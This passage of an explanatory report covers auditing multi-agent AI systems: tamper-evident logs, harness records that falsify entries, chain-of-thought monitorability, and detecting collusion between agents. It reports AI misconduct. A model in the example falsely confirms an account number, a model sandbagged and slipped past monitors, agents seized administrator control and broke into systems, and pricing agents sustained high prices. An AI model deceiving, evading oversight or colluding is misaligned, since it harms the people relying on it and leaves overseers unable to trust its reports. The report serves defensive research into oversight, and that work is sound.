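The packet also controls whether the decision takes effect. The system checks that the packet is signed and that its fingerprint matches the trace. It then checks that agreement between the agent's plan and trace meets a threshold τ, and that differences between groups stay within a tolerance ε. If any check fails, the system flags the decision, alerts a person and reverses it. For a bank payment, these checks would have to come before step 11.

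The checks might not have stopped this payment. B's packet would contain a confirmation, an approval and a payment that followed the plan, all properly signed. R's packet might fail if R had planned to check the number and did not, but the description of the checks does not give a formula for agreement or a value for the threshold.

Raza and colleagues suggest linking the packets from a team of agents into a graph, which could show that C had relied on R. However, their sample packet has no field for messages or for links to other packets. Their list of the packet's parts also omits the agent's use of memory, which their table of requirements includes.

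Nobody appears to have tested the packet, and the survey contains no trial of it. Chaduvula and colleagues, who belong to the same group, describe it more simply as an explanation, the evidence linked to it, and signals for verifying it. Their results come from a separate experiment, in which a judge model read traces of airline bookings and web research without knowing which runs had succeeded, and marked where the agent had broken any of a list of rules. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and was associated with a 49% lower chance of success. This is a reason to record changes of state, but it does not establish that an auditor would work better with a packet than with the raw trace.

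### What builders mean by transparency

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), Naik, Passi and colleagues interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who both build and use multi-agent systems. Eight had technical roles, such as software developer, and five had other roles, such as product manager or designer. The interviewees meant quite different things by transparency.

Several participants wanted to see the inner workings to find faults. One said, "I want to know at every moment, what does this agent know", which is in effect the first field in the record table. Another wanted a log of the interactions between agents, because one event sets off the next. For others, transparency meant telling users what the system cannot do, publishing the code so others can repeat the results, or documenting the data used to train the model.

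The participants also disagreed about how to show what agents do. One would display a conversation between agents as a group chat and a business process as a diagram with arrows. Another objected that the interface doesn't have to be a chat just because agents talk to each other. For the payment run, a chat window would show R's reassuring message at step 8, while a diagram would be more likely to show that no arrow came from the register.

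Naik and colleagues conclude that developers, users and those responsible for governance have different needs, which can conflict. Detail that helps a developer can overwhelm a user, and a summary for users may omit what a compliance audit requires. Raza and colleagues propose producing different views from the same trace, which should reduce the conflict if the trace is detailed enough.

The study's title comes from a problem one participant raised. Businesses will need transparency before they rely on agents, but they first want to know whether the agents work at all, so there is little early demand for transparency. Another participant said that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, nobody can recover fields that the system never recorded. All 13 participants came from one company, and the study concerns builders, so it provides little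 evidence about what an auditor or an unpaid supplier would ask for.

### Cost, volume and privacy

Storing transcripts is cheap. A thousand runs a day, each as large as the median persistent run in Unfinished-Bench (169 kilobytes), would produce about 62 gigabytes a year. The cost rises if the system saves the model's full input at every step, because each input repeats most of the one before. If each of n steps adds c kilobytes, the total is

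c · n(n + 1) / 2

If a run of 100 steps adds 169 kilobytes of new text, saving the full input to every step would take about 8.5 megabytes, 50 times as much. Developers can avoid most of this by storing each piece of text once and having every step refer to the pieces it used.

Recording the links between agents takes almost no space. The main field for trace identifiers, which MCP now supports, is 55 characters long. Readers' attention is more limited than storage. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry changed the way it records chat history because logging every message as a separate event produced too many events in long conversations, and they were hard to search. A company can record in detail but open most of the record only when something goes wrong.

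Privacy is the more serious objection. A full record of the payment run contains the supplier's mail and bank details, and records of other agents may contain medical or personnel files. OpenTelemetry's conventions therefore leave out message contents unless the operator chooses to record them. Without the contents, the payment log would show that C approved something B had sent, but not that C had compared R's number with itself.

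As a compromise, the company can keep the structure of the run in one store and the contents in another with stricter access. It can then delete personal data when the law requires it and still keep the order of events. MCP makes the structure easier to record, since the header of each web request now includes the names of the operation and the tool, and a gateway can log them without reading the rest. The company can also replace an account number with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from it. The same fingerprint at steps 3, 5 and 10 would show that the agents were using the same number. The calculation has to include a secret key, because account numbers follow known patterns and an outsider could otherwise try them until one matched.

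Someone who collects the records of many firms would learn a great deal about all of them, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues discuss how such visibility could concentrate power. Firms can avoid a central archive by exchanging only identifiers and keeping the contents of their logs private until there is an incident. The auditor then has to rely on each firm to hand over its part of the record complete and unaltered, although a tamper-evident log would make later changes detectable.

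## Whether the record is complete and true

Once the 48,000 euros are gone, the payment company asks R's developer for R's log. The log is useful as evidence only if it has four properties.

| Property | Meaning | How it could fail in the payment run |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every relevant event has an entry | The log omits B's question at step 6 |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since the recorder wrote them | R's developer deletes the word "confirmed" afterwards |
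| Correct attribution | Each entry names the agent that acted | A different copy of R sent the message |
| Truthfulness | What the entry describes really happened | The log shows a register lookup that R never made |

A log is truthful if its entries accurately record what happened, so a truthful log still contains R's false message at step 8. Cryptography protects integrity and attribution well, but completeness and truthfulness depend mostly on who writes the log and where.

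### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function calculates the fingerprint, or hash, of a text of any length. Changing one character produces a different code, and finding a second text with the same code is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

Here eₖ is the k-th entry, hₖ is its hash, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose R's developer changes "confirmed" to "not confirmed" in the second of three entries. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

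| Entry | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| e₁: R copies the account number | a3 | a3 |
| e₂: R tells B that the number is confirmed | 7f | 52 |
| e₃: R closes the task | c9 | 1d |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 52 for the second entry, but the log shows 7f. If the developer replaces 7f with 52, the third hash no longer matches, because it covers the second. No later hash covers the last entry, so tampering there can go undetected. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at all but the final entry.

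### Why someone else must hold the hash

R's developer controls the whole log, so it can recalculate every hash after the edit. The new chain, ending in 1d, is consistent. Someone can expose the change only if they have the old value, c9, from another source.

One solution is a signed commitment. R's developer signs the statement "entry 3 has hash c9" and gives it to the payment company during the run. A log that later ends in 1d would contradict that signed statement. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the integrity of logs on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Even a signed log offers little protection against its owner if the owner keeps the only copy of the signature, because the owner can then sign a new version.

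The developer could also keep two logs, and give the company a commitment from one and the auditor a commitment from the other. Each log would pass its own check. The company and the auditor would discover that there were two logs only by comparing their commitments, or by both consulting a public log, where everyone sees the same entries.

Publishing every entry would be expensive and would expose private information, so such systems publish one hash for a whole batch. They build a Merkle tree by hashing each entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100, the owner needs to supply at most seven other hashes and none of the other entries.

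Bindschaedler and colleagues write the roots to a public blockchain. This exposed forks at all ten positions they tested, whereas their system exposed none without publication. They estimate that publishing a root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. An intruder could still rewrite events not yet covered by a published root, which is up to 100 seconds of activity at one event per second.

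Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that parties who can agree beforehand on a public log or a timestamping service may find that cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. The payment company and its suppliers of agents already have contracts, so they could probably agree on such a log or service.

### PeerReview, step by step

These methods protect a log but do not check whether the behaviour in it was correct. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, combined the two for networks whose computers belong to different organisations. Their system works as follows:

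1. Each computer has its own signing key and keeps a hash-chained log of its inputs and outputs.
2. Before sending a message, a computer logs it and attaches a signed copy of the resulting hash. The recipient checks the signature, logs the message and returns its own signed hash. Each side now has proof that the other logged the exchange.
3. Several other computers act as witnesses for each computer. They collect the hashes it has signed and demand the log entries in between. A computer with two versions of its log cannot produce a single chain that fits all those hashes.
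4. The witnesses load a reference copy of the computer's program, feed it the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the logged ones. Any difference proves a fault.
5. If a computer does not answer, the others suspect it until it does. They do not treat silence as proof, because a slow network can look the same as a refusal.

PeerReview guarantees that if a computer breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct computer, the correct computers will eventually expose, or permanently suspect, at least one faulty computer involved. It also guarantees that no correct computer will ever expose another correct computer or suspect it forever. These guarantees hold only if the programs are deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same outputs), messages eventually arrive, nobody can forge signatures, and each computer or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

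PeerReview cannot verify information that comes from outside the system. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. R's outdated account number is a similar case, since a witness could confirm that R received the number and passed it on, but not whether the supplier still used it. PeerReview also enforces only the program's rules, so behaviour that defeats the program's purpose without breaking them goes unpunished.

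The overhead was noticeable in 2007. Signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request and reply. In an email system where each computer had five witnesses, average traffic per computer rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

### What carries over to language models

Signed messages and receipts work for agents too, because they don't depend on how the sender produced the message. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses them in a shared record where each message must also cite the earlier messages it acts on. If someone deletes R's confirmation, B's receipt and C's citations still refer to it, so the auditor can see that a message from R is missing. Like any record of messages, this one misses influence outside the recorded channel, as Du and Chen acknowledge.

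Replay is much harder to carry over to language models. PeerReview can handle a program that uses random numbers by storing the seed that generates them, but even a fixed seed may not be enough for a language model. A server that handles several requests at once may add numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can change the output. Du and Chen obtained exact replays by fixing the model, software and seed, and by running one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. For commercial models that a provider hosts, they use repeated runs and a confidence interval instead. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) uses exact re-execution for a narrower purpose, to confirm that an agent used the model, prompt and settings it declared.

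Replay can expose faults in PeerReview because the reference program defines correct behaviour. A language model's weights determine what the model does, whether or not it is correct. Even with an exact replay, if a witness reran R and got the same false confirmation, the outputs would match and the witness would find no fault.

Haeberlen and colleagues suggest checking the log against written rules instead, which suits agents better. The payment company could check whether C opened the supplier register before approving, without rerunning anything. But Nian and colleagues point out that a missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If the log leaves out tool calls, the auditor cannot tell whether C obeyed the rule.

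### A sealed record can still be false

A hash chain protects an entry only after the recorder writes it. In most agent systems, the recorder is the harness that runs the agent's loop. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the harness of aider, a coding agent, write false records. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 records passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

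Unaltered software can produce misleading records too. When a model sent the harness SWE-agent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5 had tool calls missing from the record, and nothing in the record showed that they were missing. The researchers found misleading gaps or additions in only 33 of 365 unaltered records, and nearly all of those 33 were SWE-agent's. But none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself.

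Careful reading does not solve the problem. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether the records had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records identified as altered | Unaltered records wrongly identified as altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

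Gemini found the most alterations largely because it was quick to suspect any record.

Checking the harness's record against a second one from a separate source did work. A program outside the harness logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. Anything that appeared only in this log had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record had been invented or changed. On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records, though in 15 of them it found real omissions, which were SWE-agent's missing calls.

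Dai and colleagues also tested a harness that changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model. The logged traffic and the harness's record then both showed the false pass. The ledger of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed, because it had recorded the failure exit code that the test program returned to the operating system.

The second record can be trusted only if its keeper can be, but the model's provider may hold its own copies of the calls to check it against. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. The experiments covered only one operator and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the ledger's performance on runs lasting days is unknown. In the payment run, a ledger of this kind could confirm that no register lookup was missing from R's log.

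### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

Agents have altered parts of their own transcripts. An agent that can write to its log can change it, and an agent that controls the machine can also stop the recorder or use its signing key. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents in a security evaluation gained administrator control of a shared internal service in June 2026. They could have changed or deleted any log on that service. METR's investigation of the agents also had gaps in its data.

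Publishing hashes protects only entries written before an intruder takes over the machine, so Bindschaedler and colleagues make no promise about later ones. They also exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry to protect. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which also anchors its records in a blockchain, lists unauthorised channels and incomplete capture of agents' messages among the threats.

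The operator can reduce this risk by routing all outbound network traffic through the logging program. Dai and colleagues confined each of their 84 runs to a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no connection bypassed it.

*PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, also keeps the signing key from the agent. A separate service records the agent's tool calls and signs its messages. Each message carries the log records that support its claims, with proof that they come from the log. At step 8, R could not have attached a record of a register lookup it never made, so B could have rejected the confirmation before paying. The recipient has to require this evidence, though, and a genuine lookup in an outdated register would still pass.

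### What verifiable logs cost

Several of the 2026 proposals include measurements. *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library for AI-assisted work, compares its hash-chained records with a plain list in memory. Nian and colleagues report a higher figure, partly because the system they tested also checks each action before allowing it.

| System | With protection | Without protection |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave, time per event | 22.42 microseconds | 0.24 microseconds |
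| Agent Flight Recorder, median time per event | 47.6 microseconds | 20.3 microseconds |
| Agent Flight Recorder, storage per event | 512 bytes | 272 bytes |
| Nian and colleagues, median time added per action | 8.3 milliseconds | not applicable |

A single model call or web request typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so none of these delays justifies going without protection. The second ledger of Dai and colleagues takes up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checks, though they calculate that 1.08 times would be enough. All these figures come from the systems' own developers, and those for the Flight Recorder rest mainly on artificial workloads.

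Speed is also easier to measure than completeness. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions, proposes testing completeness by restarting parts of the system during a run and counting what share of the calls that reached a tool have a log entry. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect.

### The chain of thought as evidence

If R's trace includes its chain of thought, an investigator will want to read what R wrote just before step 8. The value of this text depends on whether it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the process that led to the action, and whether it is *monitorable*, meaning that a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour. Even unfaithful text can reveal misbehaviour, and agents do sometimes write down evidence against themselves, as when those in Unfinished-Bench wrote down a rule and then broke it.

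Recent evidence suggests that investigators can count on this less than before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was lower at most output lengths. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

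When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model that has to work out a long plan in writing leaves more for a monitor to find.

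OpenAI still considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The lower count is reassuring if the flags reflect what the model did. But if the monitors relied partly on its chain of thought, a less revealing chain of thought would also have reduced the count.

Developers still use this evidence because they have little to replace it. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". Tool calls show what an agent did but often not what it was trying to achieve, and the reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out.

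OpenAI is extending its monitoring. According to its report on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into that company's systems in July, it aims to cover every workload where a model has access to tools. The monitors read the available reasoning together with the agent's actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but this estimate concerns models older than Astra.

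Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last, and monitorability seems to be one of them. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the chain of thought out of their flight recorder. They argue that it varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out makes the record easier to share but removes leads an investigator might use.

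How much the text can prove depends on its content. If R wrote "I have not checked, but I will say it is confirmed" before step 8, that would be strong evidence that R had no basis for its message, especially if the tool log contained no lookup. If R wrote "I have checked the register", the auditor would still need the record of the lookup to verify this.

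## Telling coordination from communication and collusion

Even with a complete and truthful record of everything R, B and C wrote and did, the payment company's auditor has to work out whether the agents acted together and whether the rules allowed it. Agents *communicate* when one sends information and another receives it. *Coordination* requires their actions to depend on one another, and it becomes *collusion* when it breaks their rules or defies their principals. Communication and coordination can each occur without the other.

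### Four hard cases

| Case | Communication | Coordination | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B warns C about a supplier, and C decides as it would have anyway | Yes | No | No |
| Two sellers' agents keep prices high by watching each other | No messages | Yes | Depends on the rules |
| Two copies of B pick the same supplier because they are the same model | No | No | No |
| R, B and C divide the work as the company instructed | Yes | Yes | No |

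The log and the message graph look the same whether or not B's warning changed what C did, so the auditor needs to know what C would have done without the warning.

Two copies of a model that read the same offers will often choose the same supplier because they share a model and inputs, without either copy influencing the other. This agreement can still do harm. If C runs on the same model as R, it may overlook the same errors, so its approval is a weaker second check. Cutting the channel between C and R would not help, but using a different model for C might.

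When agents cooperate as instructed, only the rules separate them from colluders. If R and C privately agreed to pass each other's work unchecked, their messages could be as friendly and efficient as those of a team doing its job. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, a framework for auditing collusion, therefore build the principal's intention into their definition. Let F be the score that the team is supposed to maximise, x* the agents' joint choice in normal operation, and x̃ their joint choice when some of them form a coalition. For some positive amount Δ, the coalition is collusive if

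F(x*) − F(x̃) ≥ Δ

The definition makes the harm measurable, but F also falls when two agents coordinate badly, so a drop in F alone is not enough to infer what they were trying to do. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they infer collusion from behaviour, not intent.

The sellers are the most disputed case. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a broad definition, under which learning algorithms collude whenever they produce prices or profits above the competitive level without humans designing them to. If collusion requires a broken rule, whether the sellers colluded depends on whose rule it is. A shop owner who asked her agent to maximize long-run profit got what she wanted, but her customers and the competition authority may object.

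### High prices without a message

Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and could leave itself notes for the next round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. The agents had no channel between them other than the prices.

In the basic version of the market, each unit costs 1 to supply. If firm 1 charges p₁ and its rival p₂, firm 1 sells

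q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Putting a few prices into this formula gives each firm's profit per round.

| Prices | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist would set | 34 | 34 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.65, firm 2 charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

Both firms earn more when prices are high, but either can earn even more for a round by undercutting the other. In economic theory, high prices therefore last only if each firm expects undercutting to provoke retaliation.

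Fish and colleagues ran each of two prompts 21 times, and with both, the agents settled on prices above the competitive level. One prompt added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The profitability prompt led to higher prices, with total profits close to a monopolist's. According to the August 2026 version of the paper, the findings also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2. The market is far simpler than a real one, but *Institutional AI* (2026) cites similar findings for older learning algorithms, and for language-model firms that divided markets between them without direct communication.

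Two agents might also price high independently. Competition authorities have a related problem with cartels whose meetings leave no record. One of their tools is the statistical screen, a search through prices or bids for patterns that competition does not easily explain, such as prices that stay still while costs move. Fish and colleagues ran a regression that works in much the same way. With the prompt that stressed profitability, they estimated an agent's price in round t as

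pₜ = constant + 0.484 · (own price in round t−1) + 0.103 · (rival's price in round t−1)

When the rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower on average, and part of that reduction carried over into later rounds. With the other prompt, the response was about a fifth as strong (0.022). This pattern is consistent with mild retaliation. In real markets, prices also move together because firms face the same changes in costs and demand, so a screen can only flag cases for investigation. Here, costs and the demand formula stayed fixed throughout each run, which rules out the most common innocent explanation.

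At each of 1,008 points in earlier runs, Fish and colleagues also replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, trying three different sentences. On average, this raised the next price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. In a similar experiment, a plan to undercut the rival lowered the next price by about as much. Concern about price wars is therefore part of the cause, though apparently a modest part. Someone reading the agents' plans could easily have missed it, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mention a price war.

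### What the messages leave out

Coordination can be detected without reading messages, as with the pricing agents, which had none to read. When agents do exchange messages, reading them may not reveal it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents that discuss a case for four rounds and then vote on two options, one of which the evidence supports. In 1,000 runs, some members had secret instructions to push the unsupported option through without being noticed. In 57% of those runs, none of the colluders argued for that option in public before the vote.

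A classifier given every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of the attempts when set to flag 1% of innocent committees. An auditor with access to the colluders' private channel would have seen much more, although a member acting alone had no such channel.

A reader with access to every channel can see agents' plans and promises but must look elsewhere for their effects. Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan in their messages to favour one another but often choose actions that don't. In one set of runs with the model Kimi K2, the colluding agents still had better choices available on their turns but did not take them.

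### Opening and closing the channel

A more direct test is to run the same kind of task with the channel open and with it closed. Suppose the payment company has two purchasing agents. Each picks one of ten suppliers for an order, and the company gets a discount if both pick the same one. The company runs 200 similar orders and opens a channel between the agents for a random half of them. It repeats the test with a different pair of agents.

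| Pair | Same supplier, channel open | Same supplier, channel closed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 88 of 100 | 82 of 100 | 6 points |
| Agents built on different models | 70 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 45 points |

Agents choosing at random would agree on about 10 orders in 100. The two copies agree most often, but they agree nearly as often when they cannot talk. With this many orders, the 95% interval for the difference between their agreement with and without the channel runs from about −4 to 16 points, so the channel may have had no effect. The mixed pair agrees less often, but the channel clearly increases its agreement, with an interval of about 33 to 57 points.

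These figures can show coordination but not collusion, because collusion depends on what the company wanted from the agents. If the company wants the discount, the mixed pair is doing its job. If it had asked for two independent recommendations, the same 45 points would mean the agents had broken its rule.

The comparison also assumes that closing the channel stops the agents from communicating. Two agents that can see each other's orders in a shared database may be able to communicate through those orders instead. An open channel gives agents more text to read, which can change their behaviour whatever the text contains. The company could check for this effect with a third set of orders, in which the channel carries only irrelevant messages.

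Nakamura and colleagues made this kind of comparison with 19 models. In one of their simulated workplaces, agents represent software engineers who have to divide up a list of tickets. The agents discuss who should do what, and then each claims one ticket or none. The team's score rises with the number and urgency of the tickets claimed, and falls when two agents claim the same one.

For each model, the researchers ran ten random set-ups with all agents on one public channel, then repeated the same set-ups with a private channel added for two randomly chosen agents. They did not tell the two agents to collude or hint that they should. A judge model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The researchers measured actions by the pair's advantage, which is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's. An agent's regret is how much more reward it could have earned by changing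 only its own choice.

| Measure | Average change with the private channel | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's collusion score | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Pair's advantage over the others | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

The private channel reliably changed what the agents wrote but not what they did. According to the paper's abstract, most models showed a propensity to collude. For actions, the basis for this is that 11 of the 19 models had a change above zero, which is about the number expected by chance. The statistical appendix makes a weaker claim, describing the effect mainly as attempted collusion in the agents' communication.

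Even that may be too strong, because on one of the judge's three scales a score of 2 stands for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. The paper's example of unprompted collusion is an agent that privately claims a poster-copying task and suggests its partner pick something else to avoid duplicates. An average rise of half a point probably means agents with a private channel use it to coordinate.

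The effect was much clearer when the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward. The judge's score then rose by at least one point for 15 of the 19 models, and the pair's advantage also rose for 15. Without that instruction, the best evidence of an effect on actions comes from GPT-4.1 mini. In 50 set-ups, the private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But Nakamura and colleagues chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, and they call the result exploratory.

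An auditor would also have a harder task than the researchers, who knew which two agents to watch. With 20 agents there are 190 possible pairs, and some will look suspicious by chance.

### Comparing the whole with its parts

A second family of tests does not require a closed channel. It uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and the outcome is whether the coins match. Either coin alone provides 0 bits about the outcome, but both together provide 1 bit. Subtracting what the coins provide separately from what they provide together gives 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit of *synergy*, which is information available only from the combination.

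Suppose two copies of a model always give the same answer, equally likely to be yes or no, and this answer is the outcome. Each copy alone provides 1 bit about the outcome, and the two together also provide 1 bit, so the result is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. A negative value is a sign of redundancy, so the measure is useful for recognising agents that merely act alike.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied this idea to a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each name a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all of them respond to "too high" with the same large cut, the total drops past the target, so it helps if they respond differently. One of Riedl's measures is

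S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Vₜ is the group's total error in round t and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess, adjusted for its equal share of the target. A positive S means that the group's error predicts the next error better than the members' separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. Riedl compared the real games with shuffled data. One kind of shuffle shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which preserved each agent's own pattern but broke any alignment between them.

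He ran 200 groups with each of three prompts: the plain rules, the rules with an invented personality for each agent, and the personalities plus an instruction to think about what the others might do. Pooled over all groups, the evidence for synergy was very strong (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Yet only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the usual 5% level, fewer than chance would produce. Presumably many groups had small effects in the same direction.

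The instruction to think about others had the clearest effect. The guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably predicted the group's next error only in groups that received this instruction. But these groups did not solve the game significantly more often.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses Riedl's experiment as an example of how to test the popular claim that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts. A developer who can run hundreds of games can use such a test to distinguish one team design from another, but an auditor with one payment run could conclude almost nothing from it. The measure also doesn't show whether the agents' purpose is good or bad, so a high value could come from a well-organised team or a cartel.

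### Reading the models' internal activity

Some researchers look for collusion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They train small classifiers, called *probes*, on these activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) trained probes for four openly available models, using the activations at the end of each agent's public messages. The probes separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly on NARCBench, the paper's own test set.

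Mohsin and Rahman suspected that this result was misleading. In the earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added refusers to their simulated committees, which were agents that received the same instruction with a note saying that they had decided not to follow it.

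The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen colluder above a randomly chosen innocent agent. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe trained by the published method scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. Another published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt because its code was not available, flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

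They then trained two probes of their own, the first on examples that included refusers and the second only on agents that had all received the same instruction and chosen for themselves whether to join in. For the last row of the table, however, they added honest agents to the second probe's training data.

| Test | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers, AUROC | 1.00 | 0.93 |
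| The same, after deleting the instruction and private messages from the context | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, with 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The probe trained with refusers seems excellent until the instruction is removed, so it must have relied mostly on the instruction. The probe trained on free choices keeps more of its accuracy, which suggests that the activations contain some information about the agent's decision. But its worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private. It seems to detect private agreement more than intent to deceive, so it confuses coordination with collusion.

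Timing can also distort such tests. A rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but it detected nothing before the vote, when an alarm might still be useful.

A probe that recognises instructions can still be useful when the monitor cannot see those instructions, for instance after someone has tampered with an agent. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But with its alarm threshold unchanged, it also flagged 21 to 28% of the innocent runs.

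This evidence all comes from simulations with modest-sized models, and probes need access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Simpler methods sometimes work better. On another group's recordings of agents that colluded openly without being instructed to, the probe scored 0.50, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.89. An auditor should therefore start with the messages if people can read them.

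### When people cannot read the messages

Agents that work together may shorten their messages, and those on OpenAI's 2026 message boards developed their own conventions. Shorthand saves time and money, since providers usually charge by the token, but it also affects how messages look to a judge model. In Colosseum, agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote little more than which ticket they would take and why, and their collusion score did not change when they had a private channel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents wrote long messages about their skills and preferences, and their score rose. Nakamura and colleagues could not say which qualities of the messages made the difference, so a judge model may be rating style as much as conduct.

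An auditor can test an interpretation of an agent's shorthand by rewriting the message in plain language and giving the new version to the recipient in a rerun. If the recipient acts as before over many runs, the interpretation is probably right. If it acts differently, the rewrite has lost something that affected its behavior.

The same test, comparing behaviour with the channel open and closed, also helps when content is hidden in text that reads normally, because it works whether or not anyone can read the messages. Mohsin and Rahman cite theoretical work showing that agents can make such content impossible to detect from the text alone. Rewriting every message before delivery may destroy hidden content, but it can also corrupt details such as account numbers.

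Agents can exchange information without using text. Before a language model picks each token, it computes vectors, which are lists of numbers, often several thousand long. Developers can build systems in which one agent passes these vectors directly to another. The recipient may then get details that would have been lost if the sender had put its results into words.

A rough calculation shows how much more a vector can hold. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most

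log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits

while a vector of 5,000 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 80,000 bits, almost 5,000 times as much. This is an upper limit, and much of that room may hold nothing useful. It does show why developers find the idea attractive, and also why a short text summary of a vector cannot be complete.

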